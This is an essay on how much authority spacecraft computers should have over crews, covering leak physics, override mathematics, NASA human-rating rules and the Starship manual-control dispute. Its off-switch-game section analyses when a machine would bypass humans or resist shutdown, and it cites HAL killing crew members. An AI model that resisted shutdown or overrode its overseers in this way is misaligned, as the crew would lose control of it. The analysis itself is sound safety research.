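V is the cabin's volume in cubic metres, and τ is the time constant, the time the pressure takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. For a cabin of 100 cubic metres and a hole of 1 square centimetre, τ is about 5,050 seconds, or 84 minutes. The pressure takes 84 × ln(101 / 70) ≈ 31 minutes to fall from 101 kilopascals (kPa), its value at sea level, to 70 kPa.

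The formula assumes that the air stays at a constant temperature. Expanding air cools, but *Tank Blowdown Math* explains that air expanding slowly has time to absorb heat from its surroundings. *Gasdynamics of rapid and explosive decompressions of pressurized aircraft including active venting* (Pagani and Carrera, 2016) traces models of punctured spacecraft back to 1954, some of which assume constant temperature and others no heat exchange. If the air absorbed no heat from the cabin walls, the same fall would take about 23 minutes, so the real figure lies between 23 and 31 minutes.

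An answer from Mars at its farthest would come too late in either case. But a crew could still use the station's leak drill, which needs minutes rather than seconds. Enlarging the hole changes this quickly:

| Area of the hole | Width, if round | Time from 101 to 70 kPa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square centimetre | 1.1 cm | 31 minutes |
| 10 square centimetres | 3.6 cm | 3 minutes |
| 100 square centimetres | 11 cm | 19 seconds |

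An astronaut near the right hatch might be able to close it in three minutes, but nobody could find the leak, check who was inside the module and shut the hatch in 19 seconds. Only the largest of these holes justifies a machine that acts without crew approval. Even for that hole, simple automation that involves no choice could be enough, such as a door that closes when the pressure drops fast enough.

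### Expertise, speed and stress

The expertise of ground staff is harder to replace. In the talk *From Space to Street*, NASA scientist Vera (2025) counts more than 50 operators on console for the space station, with about 500 years of combined console experience, and more than 20 specialists on call. The engineers at one meeting about a fault had 747 years of combined relevant experience. When a fault is urgent, a Mars crew of four to six would have to stand in for all of them.

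According to Vera, the station averages 1.7 such faults a year that need urgent diagnosis. At the same rate, a Mars ship would have about five on a three-year voyage.

One of them happened in 2013, when a pump in one of the station's cooling loops shut itself down. Controllers restarted it, but the loop stayed too cold, and they suspected a valve. Four shifts of specialists worked around the clock for 12 days before astronauts replaced the pump module on a spacewalk. Parisi and colleagues worked through how the first two hours would go if the same failure happened on the way to Mars. In their scenario, four astronauts face about 30 alarms. One restarts the pump while another checks each step, and the other two decide which equipment to switch off before it overheats. When the restart doesn't fix the problem, they also have to test the valve by hand. Parisi and colleagues call the workload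 overwhelming.

This is a strong case for capable software, but the crew mostly need knowledge and attention, which software can supply without authority to act. Frank describes a NASA program, Advanced Caution and Warning, that ran on a laptop and could recognise about 3,500 failure modes in the Orion capsule from some 2,500 measurements. It reported what had failed and left the response to people. Flight controllers who evaluated it thought that, with enough training, it would help them understand failures and respond faster.

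NASA asked companies for more tools of this kind in early 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* lists crew-led diagnosis and understandable explanations among the agency's aims. According to ExecutiveGov, the tools should also be able to create and check a new procedure when no approved one exists. But a crew who could not have written a procedure may not be able to judge it either. If they approve whatever the software proposes, a ship nominally at level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation is effectively operating at level 7.

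Some spacecraft need software in command because people could not react quickly enough. In 2022 NASA's DART probe steered itself into the asteroid Dimorphos, and Stahl notes that its software commanded the craft alone for the whole final phase. No controller on Earth could have corrected its aim in time. But a crewed ship needs reactions that fast for only a few functions, and software on the station already handles several of them, such as stopping the fans when the pressure drops. Designers can let a computer close a valve within a second without also letting it choose the route home.

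Stress also weakens the case for the crew. In a review of research on failure detection, MITRE, an American research organisation, cites work from 1976 that divides the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. People go wrong at any step when they misunderstand the system, and the strain of a heavy workload makes them think less clearly when information is poor. An unexplained fault far from Earth would produce both a heavy workload and poor information.

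The usual reply is that automation moves human error rather than removing it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. When designers automate the easy parts, the operator keeps the hard ones and gets less practice. People who only monitor a machine lose awareness and skill, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

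Both sides can cite Bainbridge. Opponents conclude that the crew should keep doing some of the work, so that they can still do it in an emergency. Supporters conclude that partial automation is the worst arrangement and that the computer should take the hard parts too. Their conclusion holds only if the computer can do the hard parts, because otherwise a crew with even less practice will have to handle the failures it can't.

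### A crew that cannot answer

If everyone aboard is unconscious, a rule that a human aboard must approve each action prevents the computer from doing anything. A spacecraft with people aboard therefore needs at least the abilities of an empty one. According to Frank, NASA required Gateway, a station it planned near the Moon, to be able to operate for up to 21 days with neither a crew nor contact with Earth.

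Ordinary sleep is a reason for much less autonomy. If a leak leaves half an hour to respond, an alarm can wake the crew in time. At level 6, the computer acts unless the crew vetoes the action within a time limit, so it can protect an unconscious crew without taking the decision away from a conscious one.

The harder problem is how the computer determines that the crew cannot answer. If it can declare them unfit, a mistaken diagnosis could put it in command. A timer that transfers command when the crew does not respond is easier to check than a diagnosis, but it could not distinguish a crew with a broken microphone from one that had passed out. Designers can reduce that risk by putting a button in every module, wired separately from the computer, that anyone awake can press to stop the countdown. Even so, people who cannot object need the most protection from a bad decision, as the three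 hibernating astronauts on Discovery did in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### Unforeseen events and missing values

The first argument against full autonomy is that a computer may face conditions nobody planned for. An appendix on AI in the National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) warns that a machine-learning system on another planet may meet conditions that its training data did not include, even in simulation. A system that engineers had judged ready for use might then have to be rated less mature. The appendix adds that only some kinds of learning system have this problem, and that it comes with the adaptability that makes them useful.

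Spacecraft have traditionally dealt with unexpected problems by switching off everything inessential and waiting for instructions. McTigue, Parisi and colleagues point out that this safe state may not be enough when the crew cannot abort the mission and come home. On the way to Mars, a person or a computer has to work out a repair.

It is unclear whether a crew would do better than a computer. Vera describes the present response procedures as "one failure deep", so a crew facing two failures at once has no procedure to follow either. Machines have also operated for long periods in unfamiliar places. Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that an onboard planner has run more than 400 plans on the Perseverance rover since October 2023, covering over 700 Martian days and more than 20 kilometres of driving. However, scientists and engineers still chose the activities, and a rover that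 runs into a problem can stop and wait for instructions from Earth, which a ship losing air cannot do.

A different objection applies even when the computer has all the facts right. Choosing how to respond to a leak, unlike diagnosing it, requires putting a value on each outcome, and the computer's values may omit something the crew care about. In an invented example, a module is leaking with one of four astronauts inside. Sealing it at once gives the ship a 99% chance of survival but kills that person. Waiting for them to get out gives all four a 97% chance. A computer whose objective is to save the ship seals the module. One whose objective is to save as many lives as possible waits, because the expected number of survivors is then 3.88 (97% of four) rather than 2.97 (99% of three). The computer makes no error of fact or logic in either case.

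Designers can fix this example by telling the computer to count lives, but they can't list everything that matters, such as whether the trapped astronaut is the only doctor or which choices the other three could bear. Human commanders have incomplete instructions too, but they share most of the crew's unstated values. The crew can also argue with a commander during the mission, but not with a programmer who wrote the computer's objective years earlier.

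### Opacity, shared faults and blame

Stahl also notes that AI methods can be hard to trust because how they work is often unclear, and hard to test because they have to handle such varied conditions. Engineers cannot crash-test a spacecraft in a warehouse as they can a self-driving car, so they would have to do most of the testing in simulation.

Supporters answer that nobody can inspect a pilot's brain either, and that airlines certify pilots by their performance. The comparison is fair for inspection but weaker for testing. Examiners know from long experience how people generalise, so they can assume that a pilot who handles 20 varied emergencies will handle the next one in a roughly human way. They have much less experience of how a new program generalises. Some software avoids part of the problem. The Marshall planning programs, for instance, give a specific reason when they reject a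 plan, and a crew can check whether a fuel limit or timing conflict really exists.

If one computer controls the whole ship, as on Discovery, a single fault can affect every function. Engineers usually respond by adding computers, but copies help less than they seem to, because one cause can disable them all. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of two computers fails on one voyage in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both computers fail on one voyage in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as an error in their shared program, both fail on about one voyage in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

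Crew members, like identical computers, can all fail from the same cause. They breathe the same air, so a slow loss of oxygen can impair all of them before any of them notices. The best backup for either a computer or a crew is therefore something unlike it. This is a reason to keep both able to act rather than give either sole command.

Wang lists accountability among the problems that grow more urgent as autonomous systems become more capable. An agency could settle part of this problem before launch by naming the official who answers for the computer's decisions. Requiring a human to sign off on each decision is not necessarily better, because an astronaut with ten seconds to approve a plan she cannot check would take the blame for it without any real control.

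### When an override helps

The premise of all these replies is that people should be able to step in. Whether that makes a ship safer depends on how often they are right to step in, and the condition under which it does is easy to derive.

Let p be the probability that the computer's decision is wrong. Let h be the probability that the crew correct a wrong decision, and f the probability that they override a sound one by mistake. If each bad outcome costs the same amount, the expected number of bad outcomes per decision is:

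without an override: p

with an override: p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × f

The first part of the second line counts errors that the crew miss, and the second part counts sound decisions that they spoil. The override reduces the total only if

p × h > (1 − p) × f

which is the same as p > f / (h + f). If the crew catch 70% of errors and spoil 2% of sound decisions, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.72, or about 2.8%. Those rates are only illustrations, and measured human performance may be better or worse.

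Suppose a crew corrects 70% of a computer's errors but spoils 2% of its sound decisions. If the computer errs in 5% of 10,000 decisions, the crew corrects 350 of 500 errors and spoils 190 sound decisions, so bad outcomes fall from 500 to 340. If the computer errs in only 1%, the crew corrects 70 of 100 errors but spoils 198 sound decisions, so bad outcomes rise from 100 to 228. The more reliable the computer is, the fewer sound decisions the crew can spoil before its oversight does more harm than good. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a crew that still catches 70% of errors helps only if it spoils fewer than about seven sound decisions in 10,000.

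Outcomes seldom cost the same, however. If an uncorrected error costs M and a mistaken override costs W, the condition becomes p × h × M > (1 − p) × f × W. With the same crew, the threshold moves a long way:

| Costs | Override helps if the computer errs in more than |
|---|---|
| An uncorrected error costs ten times as much as a mistaken override | 0.28% of decisions |
| Both cost the same | 2.8% |
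| A mistaken override costs ten times as much as an uncorrected error | 22% |

A crew should be free to stop an optional test, since postponing it does little harm even if the computer was right to go ahead. But cancelling the engine burn that puts the ship on course for home could be fatal, so the crew should need strong evidence before they do it.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the harms and benefits of the decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. They presented expected value as one criterion among several. A designer whose priority is to avoid losing a crew might accept a worse average outcome to reduce the risk of the worst one.

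The average error rate can mislead in another way. A computer might err in 0.25% of familiar situations and 15% of unfamiliar ones. If one situation in 20 is unfamiliar, it errs about 1% of the time overall, and a general right to override looks harmful. But a crew that stepped in only in the unfamiliar cases would do a lot of good. The crew would have to recognise those cases, so a computer that reliably reports its uncertainty may be more useful than one that is slightly more accurate.

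The formula also treats errors as accidents spread over the voyage. HAL killed Poole while he was outside the ship, so the crew had almost no chance of correcting that decision. A good average value of h offers little protection against a computer that chooses to act when the crew is least able to intervene. The formula also considers each decision separately, although people learn from a series of them. A crew might be right to shut down a reliable computer after its fourth strange decision in a day, even if it would have been wrong to veto any one of them.

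### The off-switch game

An override also has to work even if the computer has an incentive to resist it. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever the goal is because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

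In the model, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. The human knows but cannot write it all down.

Suppose a ship's computer is thinking of sealing a module. It puts an 80% chance on this being good for the crew, with a value of 10, and a 20% chance on its being bad for a reason it cannot see, with a value of −30. Its options are worth:

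- **Seal at once:** 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Propose it and wait:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is the best option because a crew that always decides correctly will allow a good action and stop a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot treats the human's decision whether to switch it off as information about its goal, which is no use to the robot if it thinks it already knows the goal.

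The result weakens when the human errs. With the illustrative crew from the override calculation, who stop 70% of bad actions and 2% of good ones, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × 0.98 − 0.2 × 30 × 0.3, or about 6, which still beats acting at once. But if the computer puts the chance of harm at only 0.5%, acting at once is worth 9.80 and waiting 9.71, so it does better by ignoring the crew. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to any pattern of human error. Its comparison between acting and waiting has the same form as the override condition with unequal losses, but the machine in the game uses its own estimate of its error rate instead of the true rate. An overconfident computer would therefore bypass the crew in cases where they could have helped.

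Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which ignoring the off switch seems right. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. An astronaut starved of oxygen may be in a similar position for a few minutes, and a computer that ignored her could save her life. But a computer could also misjudge a healthy astronaut as impaired and ignore her.

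For a human who errs at random, they also derived a formula for the robot's incentive to wait:

incentive = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, σ² is the variance expressing its uncertainty, s is how sharply the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the human reverses the robot's preferred choice. The incentive is stronger when the robot is less certain and the human is more discerning. The model assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Research on stress suggests that people on spacecraft may instead do worst in emergencies, when the most is at stake.

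Making the computer more uncertain about what its crew want can also make it less useful. A computer that had no idea what they wanted would ask about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions the machine has to choose from, and a ship's computer has a great many.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and shows that even a helpful machine with a perfectly rational human sometimes does better by acting without waiting for the human's decision. In the paper's example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is old or new. Old code does little harm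 on the wrong version, but new code crashes the older system. If the assistant always asks, the best average result is 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

The same would happen on a ship where the computer follows thousands of measurements and the crew know things it cannot sense. Garber and colleagues show that giving each side better information never lowers the best result they can achieve together, but giving the human more information can sometimes make the machine defer less. A designer who wants both good results and a dependable off switch may have to trade some of one for the other.

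The main result also requires that waiting do no harm. In the sealing example, waiting for an infallible crew was worth 6 more than acting at once, so if the air lost during the delay is worth more than 6, the computer should act. The researchers who devised the game also point out that if the computer can learn what people want in some other way, it may disable its switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Veto Variable (2026)* collects these conditions and adds a finding by Ryan Carey that a machine with wrong assumptions about human values or rationality can resist correction even within a framework meant to prevent such resistance.

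*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* sets out the aim of building a machine that people can shut down safely, that neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and that does its job well while it runs. Forcing a shutdown is more dangerous on a spacecraft than in a laboratory, because a life-support computer that switched itself off whenever it was unsure could kill its crew.

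These arguments apply to systems that choose among many actions, including actions that affect their own controls. They don't apply to a simple program that closes valves, because it has no estimate of what people want and no way to protect itself.

### Limits on authority

Many designers look for ways to limit what the computer may decide alone, because they cannot count on good incentives or an alert crew. The limits can depend on the function, how much time a fault leaves to respond, and whether the action can be undone.

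Limits on which functions a computer can control are the easiest to enforce, because they can be built into the wiring. A computer with no connection to the airlock cannot open it, whatever commands it issues. The drawback is that in an unforeseen emergency, the crew may need the computer to use equipment it isn't normally connected to. A physical switch can let the crew make that connection for a limited time, provided that the computer cannot operate the switch itself.

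Urgent work can be divided by time to effect. If that time is shorter than the crew's response time, the computer acts. If it is longer than that but shorter than the wait for a reply from Earth, the crew decide with the computer's advice. If it is longer still, mission control can join in. With Mars at its farthest, the computer would handle the 19-second leak and the crew would handle the 31-minute leak, while a leak that takes months would leave time for mission control to help too. Vera proposes a similar division for Mars, in which onboard systems automate as much as is safe, the crew help with what the systems cannot solve, and the ground handles everything that isn't urgent.

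A rule that gives the computer authority when time is short is weak because it depends on an estimate of the time to effect, meaning how long a fault will take to do harm. A computer that underestimates this time, whether by mistake or by design, gives itself authority it should not have. In a 2026 request, NASA listed the prediction of time to effect among the technologies it was still looking for. A separate pressure gauge provides a check for a leak, but there may be no equally simple instrument for a fault in a power system or a program.

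Reversibility matters because it limits the harm a mistake can do. NASA lifted the station's shelter order of 5 June 2026 after about two hours, as Astronomy's *ISS crew back to normal after emergency shelter order* (2026) reports. If the precaution was unnecessary, it only interrupted the crew's morning. A computer could safely have the power to order such a precaution. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds a preference for reversible actions into the machine's objectives, as part of a proof that it will accept correction in a version of the off-switch game.

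Some actions are reversible only for a short time. For example, a crew member can reopen a hatch just after a motor has closed it. But once the pressure on the two sides differs by 10 kPa, the air presses on a half-square-metre hatch with a force of 5,000 newtons, about the weight of half a tonne. If that force holds the hatch shut, nobody can pull it open until the pressures are equal again. A manual equalising valve, usable from either side, would give a trapped astronaut more time to undo the computer's decision, but some air would escape.

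Crew attention is limited, so designers have to decide which actions need it. *The Oversight Game (2025)* treats the question of when to use scarce human oversight as separate from the question of what the humans want. Asking the crew about every reversible step would use up attention they need for the few decisions they cannot reverse.

The hardest cases are still actions that leave no time for approval and cannot be undone, such as firing explosive bolts to separate a crew capsule from a failing ship. People on the ground can decide in advance, without the pressure of an emergency, which measurements must agree before the computer fires the bolts. In any situation their rule does not cover, only an astronaut can fire them.

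## What the rules require, and the dispute over the lunar lander

NASA requires a crewed spacecraft to monitor its rocket during launch and start an abort automatically if it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because a person could not react in time. A launch abort separates the crew's capsule from the rocket and brings it back to Earth. The crew and ground controllers can also start one. NASA (2023) lists this requirement in a technical standard on human rating, along with several that give the crew the means to take over from the computer. SpaceX, which is building a version of its Starship to land astronauts on the Moon, disagrees with NASA about whether its design meets one of these requirements for crew takeover.

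The certification process is in an older directive, NPR 8705.2C, which NASA still lists among its directives although its nominal expiry date was 10 July 2025. In 2023 the agency moved the directive's technical requirements, unchanged, into the new standard. These requirements apply to Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts toward the Moon, and to its rocket. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out parallel rules for other craft that carry people beyond low Earth orbit, including lunar landers, and has separate requirements for the descent to the Moon.

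In these documents, NASA uses "autonomous" to mean independent of Earth and "automated" to mean controlled automatically instead of by humans. If a crew flew a ship by hand with the radio off, the ship would be autonomous in NASA's sense but would have no vehicle autonomy.

### What the crew must be able to do

Both sets of rules have similar main requirements for control. A catastrophe here means a death, a permanent disability, or the loss of a major part of the craft that could lead to either.

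| Subject | What the spacecraft must provide | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | The crew can steer the flight path and attitude (the way the craft points) | Early ascent through the atmosphere, descent under parachutes, and craft with no means of changing course |
| Software override | The crew can overrule high-level automation, such as an automatic abort or a change of mode | Cases where the switch to manual control would cause a catastrophe |
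| General control | The crew can monitor and operate a system if the mission needs it, or if it would prevent a catastrophe or an abort | None listed, but a simpler control can replace one that is too complex for a person |
| Vital functions | Systems that keep the crew alive work without contact with Earth | In deep space, some slow hazards when the crew have a craft to go home in |

NASA suggests a throttle as an example of a simpler control. An astronaut could use one lever to move all the valves that meter fuel to an engine, but could not work each valve separately.

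The exception to the override rule matters most when time is short. If a computer is steering the craft during an engine burn and an abrupt handover would send it tumbling, the designer doesn't have to let the crew take over at that moment. Managers therefore have to work out before the flight which handovers would be catastrophic. They do this with NASA's technical authorities, the officials responsible for engineering, safety and health.

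The manual control rule has no such general exception. Automatic flight involves three jobs. Navigation works out where the craft is, guidance chooses a path, and flight control operates the engines and thrusters to follow it. NASA considers an independent flight control system, which bypasses failures in all three, the most robust form of manual control. At minimum, the crew must be able to bypass guidance and give flight control their own commands, so that they can fly any path the craft is capable of. Bayt's document explicitly rules out a design that limits the crew to choices the automated guidance presents.

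A lander does not comply if it shows its crew three safe landing spots on a screen and flies to whichever one they touch, however good the spots are. A lander with a hand controller that can send it in any direction could comply, even if software turns each movement of the controller into engine commands.

The craft must have a working controller and be reasonably easy to fly. NASA measures ease of flying with the Cooper-Harper scale, on which test pilots rate an aircraft from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A spacecraft with no failure in its flight controls must score 3 or better. NASA may accept a somewhat worse score if the manoeuvre is inherently difficult or a failure has degraded the controls. The crew also need to know where they are and what the craft is doing, so the designer must provide displays, cameras, windows or similar aids and test them in a realistic cockpit.

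### Protection against operators and software

NASA also requires spacecraft to tolerate human error. A craft must survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, who may be an astronaut or a flight controller, even after another system has failed. This reduces the danger from slips, such as pressing the wrong switch, but gives much less protection against an astronaut who deliberately overrides a sound decision, which is the error that counts against the crew in the override inequality.

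NASA's rules once covered more kinds of error. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a 2011 presentation on the history of the rules, recounts that the 2003 version required protection against any two human errors. NASA's Crew Office objected that some of the resulting safeguards on the space station were overbearing and did little for safety. Protecting against every kind of mistake had also made systems more complicated, which made other mistakes more likely. In 2005 the agency narrowed the rule to inadvertent actions, and in 2008 it lowered the minimum from two errors to one.

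The rules on software changed in a similar way. In 2003 NASA required redundant, independently written programs to control a craft during ascent and re-entry. The model was the Space Shuttle, which had four main computers and a fifth running separately written code, in case one error disabled all four. When NASA then compared the options for two new vehicles, the Ares rocket's engineers concluded that its flight was too short and its code too simple for the risk to justify a second program. Orion's engineers decided that a craft with people aboard should have one, running on different hardware.

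They also planned a survival mode in which the crew could breathe, communicate and control essential power without any computer, and steer by hand in an emergency re-entry. HAL's crew had no such mode. Since 2008, however, NASA has required only some way to limit the harm from hazardous software. NASA explains in a note to the rule that it is very difficult to prove that complex software is free of hazardous behaviour.

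A broader standard, NASA-STD-3001, covers how people live and work in spacecraft. NASA (2026) approved the current revision on 14 July 2026, but the requirements on automation date from 2023 and did not change materially in the two later revisions. *Applying Human Rating to the NASA-STD-3001* lists the parts of the standard that a craft must meet for human rating. They include the ability to override and shut down automation and robots, recovery from automation failures, and notice of a decision aid's limitations. The last could matter for an advisory program, since an astronaut who knows where its advice is unreliable can save her scepticism for those cases.

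NASA's software handbook interprets the requirement on vital functions to mean that life-saving systems should not depend on Earth or the crew, and it tells designers to consider cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated. The same spacecraft must therefore be able to keep people alive without their help and let them take control when they want it.

### Why NASA prescribes manual control

An agency could set a safety target and let the builder decide how to meet it. Under this approach, a fully automatic lander would pass if it was less likely to kill its crew than a piloted one. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* describes a long-running argument over whether to set such targets or require specific design features. NASA kept some required features because it could not validate the reliability analyses. A builder may calculate that its computer will fail on one landing in 1,000, but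 nobody can confirm that figure from a few flights.

This is a reasonable argument for some kind of backup, but it does not show that the backup should be a pilot, because NASA cannot validate a figure for the crew's reliability in a rare emergency either. The case for a pilot depends on the crew and the computer failing for different reasons.

The record of manual steering during launch does not settle the matter. The Saturn rockets and the Space Shuttle all let the crew steer by hand during ascent, though Shuttle crews were not allowed to for the first 90 seconds. No crew ever steered by hand during an actual launch. The backup may have been unnecessary, or it may have been a sensible precaution that no crew needed. The requirement deserves weight as evidence of what experienced engineers judged prudent, but it does not show how many deaths the power to override has prevented or caused.

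That judgement has also changed. The 1998 rules required manual control in every phase of flight. The 2003 version required it during ascent only if the vehicle's structural, thermal and performance margins allowed it. In 2005 NASA applied that condition to the whole flight, so the rules required manual control only when the crew could fly within those margins without killing or permanently disabling anyone. The 2008 version restricted the exception for tight margins to ascent through the atmosphere, and the 2023 standard keeps that wording.

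This history is relevant to Starship because, under the 2005 wording, a company could have argued that its lander was too hard to land safely by hand and so qualified for an exception. The current rules give NASA some latitude on how well a difficult craft handles but contain no exception for a difficult landing.

### A level for each function

The manual control rule doesn't specify how much the computer should do when everything is working. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003) studied that question at NASA's Johnson Space Center. They found that earlier work assumed complete autonomy was the goal for every system, without identifying how autonomous each function within a system should be. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, they proposed choosing a level for each function separately, using a method they called the Level of Autonomy Assessment Tool. Later versions are called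 FLOAAT.

As Ruscio describes the method, the designer first identifies which stage of a decision the task belongs to, then chooses a degree of automation for that stage. The stages come from the OODA loop, a model from military aviation that divides a decision into observing, orienting (making sense of what one observes), deciding and acting. They closely match the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues.

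One example is the choice of a landing spot during a descent to the Moon. The levels below are illustrative and use Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

- **Observe:** Lasers and cameras measure the ground ahead. No astronaut could read millions of measurements in a minute, so the computer collects them by itself and displays a map, which puts this stage at about level 7.
- **Orient:** The computer rates each patch of ground for slope and boulders. The crew can compare the ratings with what they see on a camera and correct them if a shadow has fooled the software. The computer supplies an assessment and the crew can reject it, so this is about level 6.
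- **Decide:** The computer picks a spot and announces it, and the crew have ten seconds to choose another. This is level 6 as well. If the fuel allowed only three seconds, a veto would be of little use, and the designer would have to start the choice earlier or accept level 7.
- **Act:** The computer steers to the spot and reports its progress, at level 7. Small corrections to the engines come too fast for anyone to approve them one at a time.

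The same lander might stay at level 4 or 5 for a decision with plenty of time, such as whether to leave the Moon a day early.

High levels of automation in this example are compatible with NASA's manual control rule. The computer can make every ordinary landing by itself, as long as the crew can take manual control and fly somewhere the software did not suggest.

### Starship's landing

NASA's auditors think Starship could become such a craft. On 10 March 2026, the agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published IG-26-004, *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*, an audit of the two landers NASA is paying for, SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's Blue Moon. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that the auditors found NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship meets the manual control requirement. NASA tracks the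 problem as a risk with a "worsening trend".

The two sides disagree about whether SpaceX is meeting the "intent" of NASA's requirement for manual control, according to a passage from the audit that ArcaMax quotes. The auditors call manual control a key element of the lander's certification and "part of an essential crew survival strategy".

Because the requirement covers any possible flight path, it leaves less room for argument than the word "intent" suggests, but designers can still dispute what counts as bypassing guidance. An abort button lets the crew return to orbit if they distrust the landing, but it would not by itself meet the minimum in Bayt's document, because the computer would still set the path. A controller that let the crew shift the landing point by a few hundred metres would come closer. But if the software blocked any movement it calculated to be unsafe, NASA and a builder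 could reasonably disagree about whether the crew were in control.

NASA OIG's later statement, *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*, describes the requirement as letting the crew override automated systems during descent. This description combines two rules with different exceptions. A builder can omit a software override if the handover would be catastrophic, but that exception doesn't apply to the separate requirement to provide manual control.

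SpaceX has not argued its side publicly in much detail. Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) notes that NASA and the companies building the landers have largely been silent about their work. Starship's design still offers some reasons to land it automatically. It is 171 feet (52 metres) tall, compared with 53 feet (16 metres) for Blue Moon and 23 feet (7 metres) for the Apollo lander. The auditors worry that its momentum could tip it over on the rough ground near the Moon's south pole. The cabin is at the top, so a pilot would be far from the legs and would probably judge the last few metres from cameras and instruments.

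The higher a lander is when something goes wrong, the more a pilot could do about it. If a lander is 200 metres up and descending at 10 metres per second, the crew have 20 seconds, or longer if they slow down, to notice that the computer is heading for a boulder field and fly past it. At a height of 4 metres and a speed of 2 metres per second, they have two seconds, and a person who has only been watching might not even find the controls in that time. These figures are invented, but any lander passes through both situations on the way down.

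A supporter of automation can fairly conclude that the computer should handle the touchdown, but whether it should also handle the earlier part of the descent, when a pilot has time to help, remains open. A fair test would also compare the pilot with a computer that has already failed, since that is when the crew would need manual control. Even a clumsy landing by hand might be better than none. But a crew might also take over from a computer that was working properly, and a 52-metre lander would leave little margin for error.

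The contracts make the disagreement harder to resolve. NASA buys landing services at a fixed price from companies that design, build and own the landers. This has controlled spending well. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reports that SpaceX's contract has grown by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%. But Turner (2026), in *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin*, argues that the arrangement lets NASA track milestones closely but gives it little leverage in a technical dispute over human rating. His title overstates the audit's finding on manual control. The auditors report a disagreement about whether Starship complies, but they don't conclude that it lacks manual control.

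NASA wants to land astronauts in 2028, and NASA Watch's *OIG Report* (2026) quotes the auditors' conclusion that SpaceX's lander will not be ready for the earlier date of June 2027. The next major step is the critical design review, where engineers check that a design is mature enough to build. The auditors warn that if NASA and SpaceX have no concrete solution by then, the review may "lock in automation as the only available landing method". The alternative would be late design changes and further delay. The auditors think this makes SpaceX more likely to request a waiver, which is formal permission not to meet the requirement.

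Blue Origin could face the same problem later, because it had not made its key decisions about manual control when the auditors wrote their report. Deciding early would be cheaper, since displays, flight software and crew training all depend on those decisions.

### The Crew Dragon waiver

NASA has granted SpaceX a waiver of this kind before, on manual control for Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. By the time Dragon first carried people, SpaceX had flown a cargo version for years. Those flights had no pilot to take over, so each success was direct evidence that the automation could fly the capsule alone. The auditors point out that Starship's lander will have no comparable history before it carries a crew.

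Flight experience is valuable, but it takes a great deal of it to establish a low failure rate. If a craft has made n flights without a failure, and the flights are independent and alike, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is:

highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After one perfect flight, the true failure rate could still be as high as 95%, so a single flawless landing would rule out almost nothing by statistics alone. After 20 perfect flights, the rate could still be as high as 14%, and it takes about 300 perfect flights to bring that limit down to 1%. Engineers learn much more from a flight than whether it succeeded, because they can compare thousands of measurements with their predictions and correct small faults. Years of cargo flights give them far more chances to do that than one demonstration does.

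The uncrewed demonstration that NASA requires of Starship will also differ from a crewed landing. According to SpacePolicyOnline, the original contract asked only for a "skeleton" version of the vehicle that did not have to leave the lunar surface. NASA later required it to lift off and fire its engines, but not to reach orbit, which Blue Origin's lander must do in its own test. The test vehicle can lack life support, airlocks and Starship's elevator. The auditors object that this departs from the principle "test like you fly", which means testing a craft in a form as close as possible to the one that will carry people.

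The missing equipment affects the argument over manual control because a lighter lander responds differently to the same thrust. A successful demonstration would show that the software can land the test vehicle, but engineers would have to rely on simulation to extend that result to the heavier crewed lander. NASA officials told the auditors that they left out life support deliberately, after weighing risk, cost and schedule.

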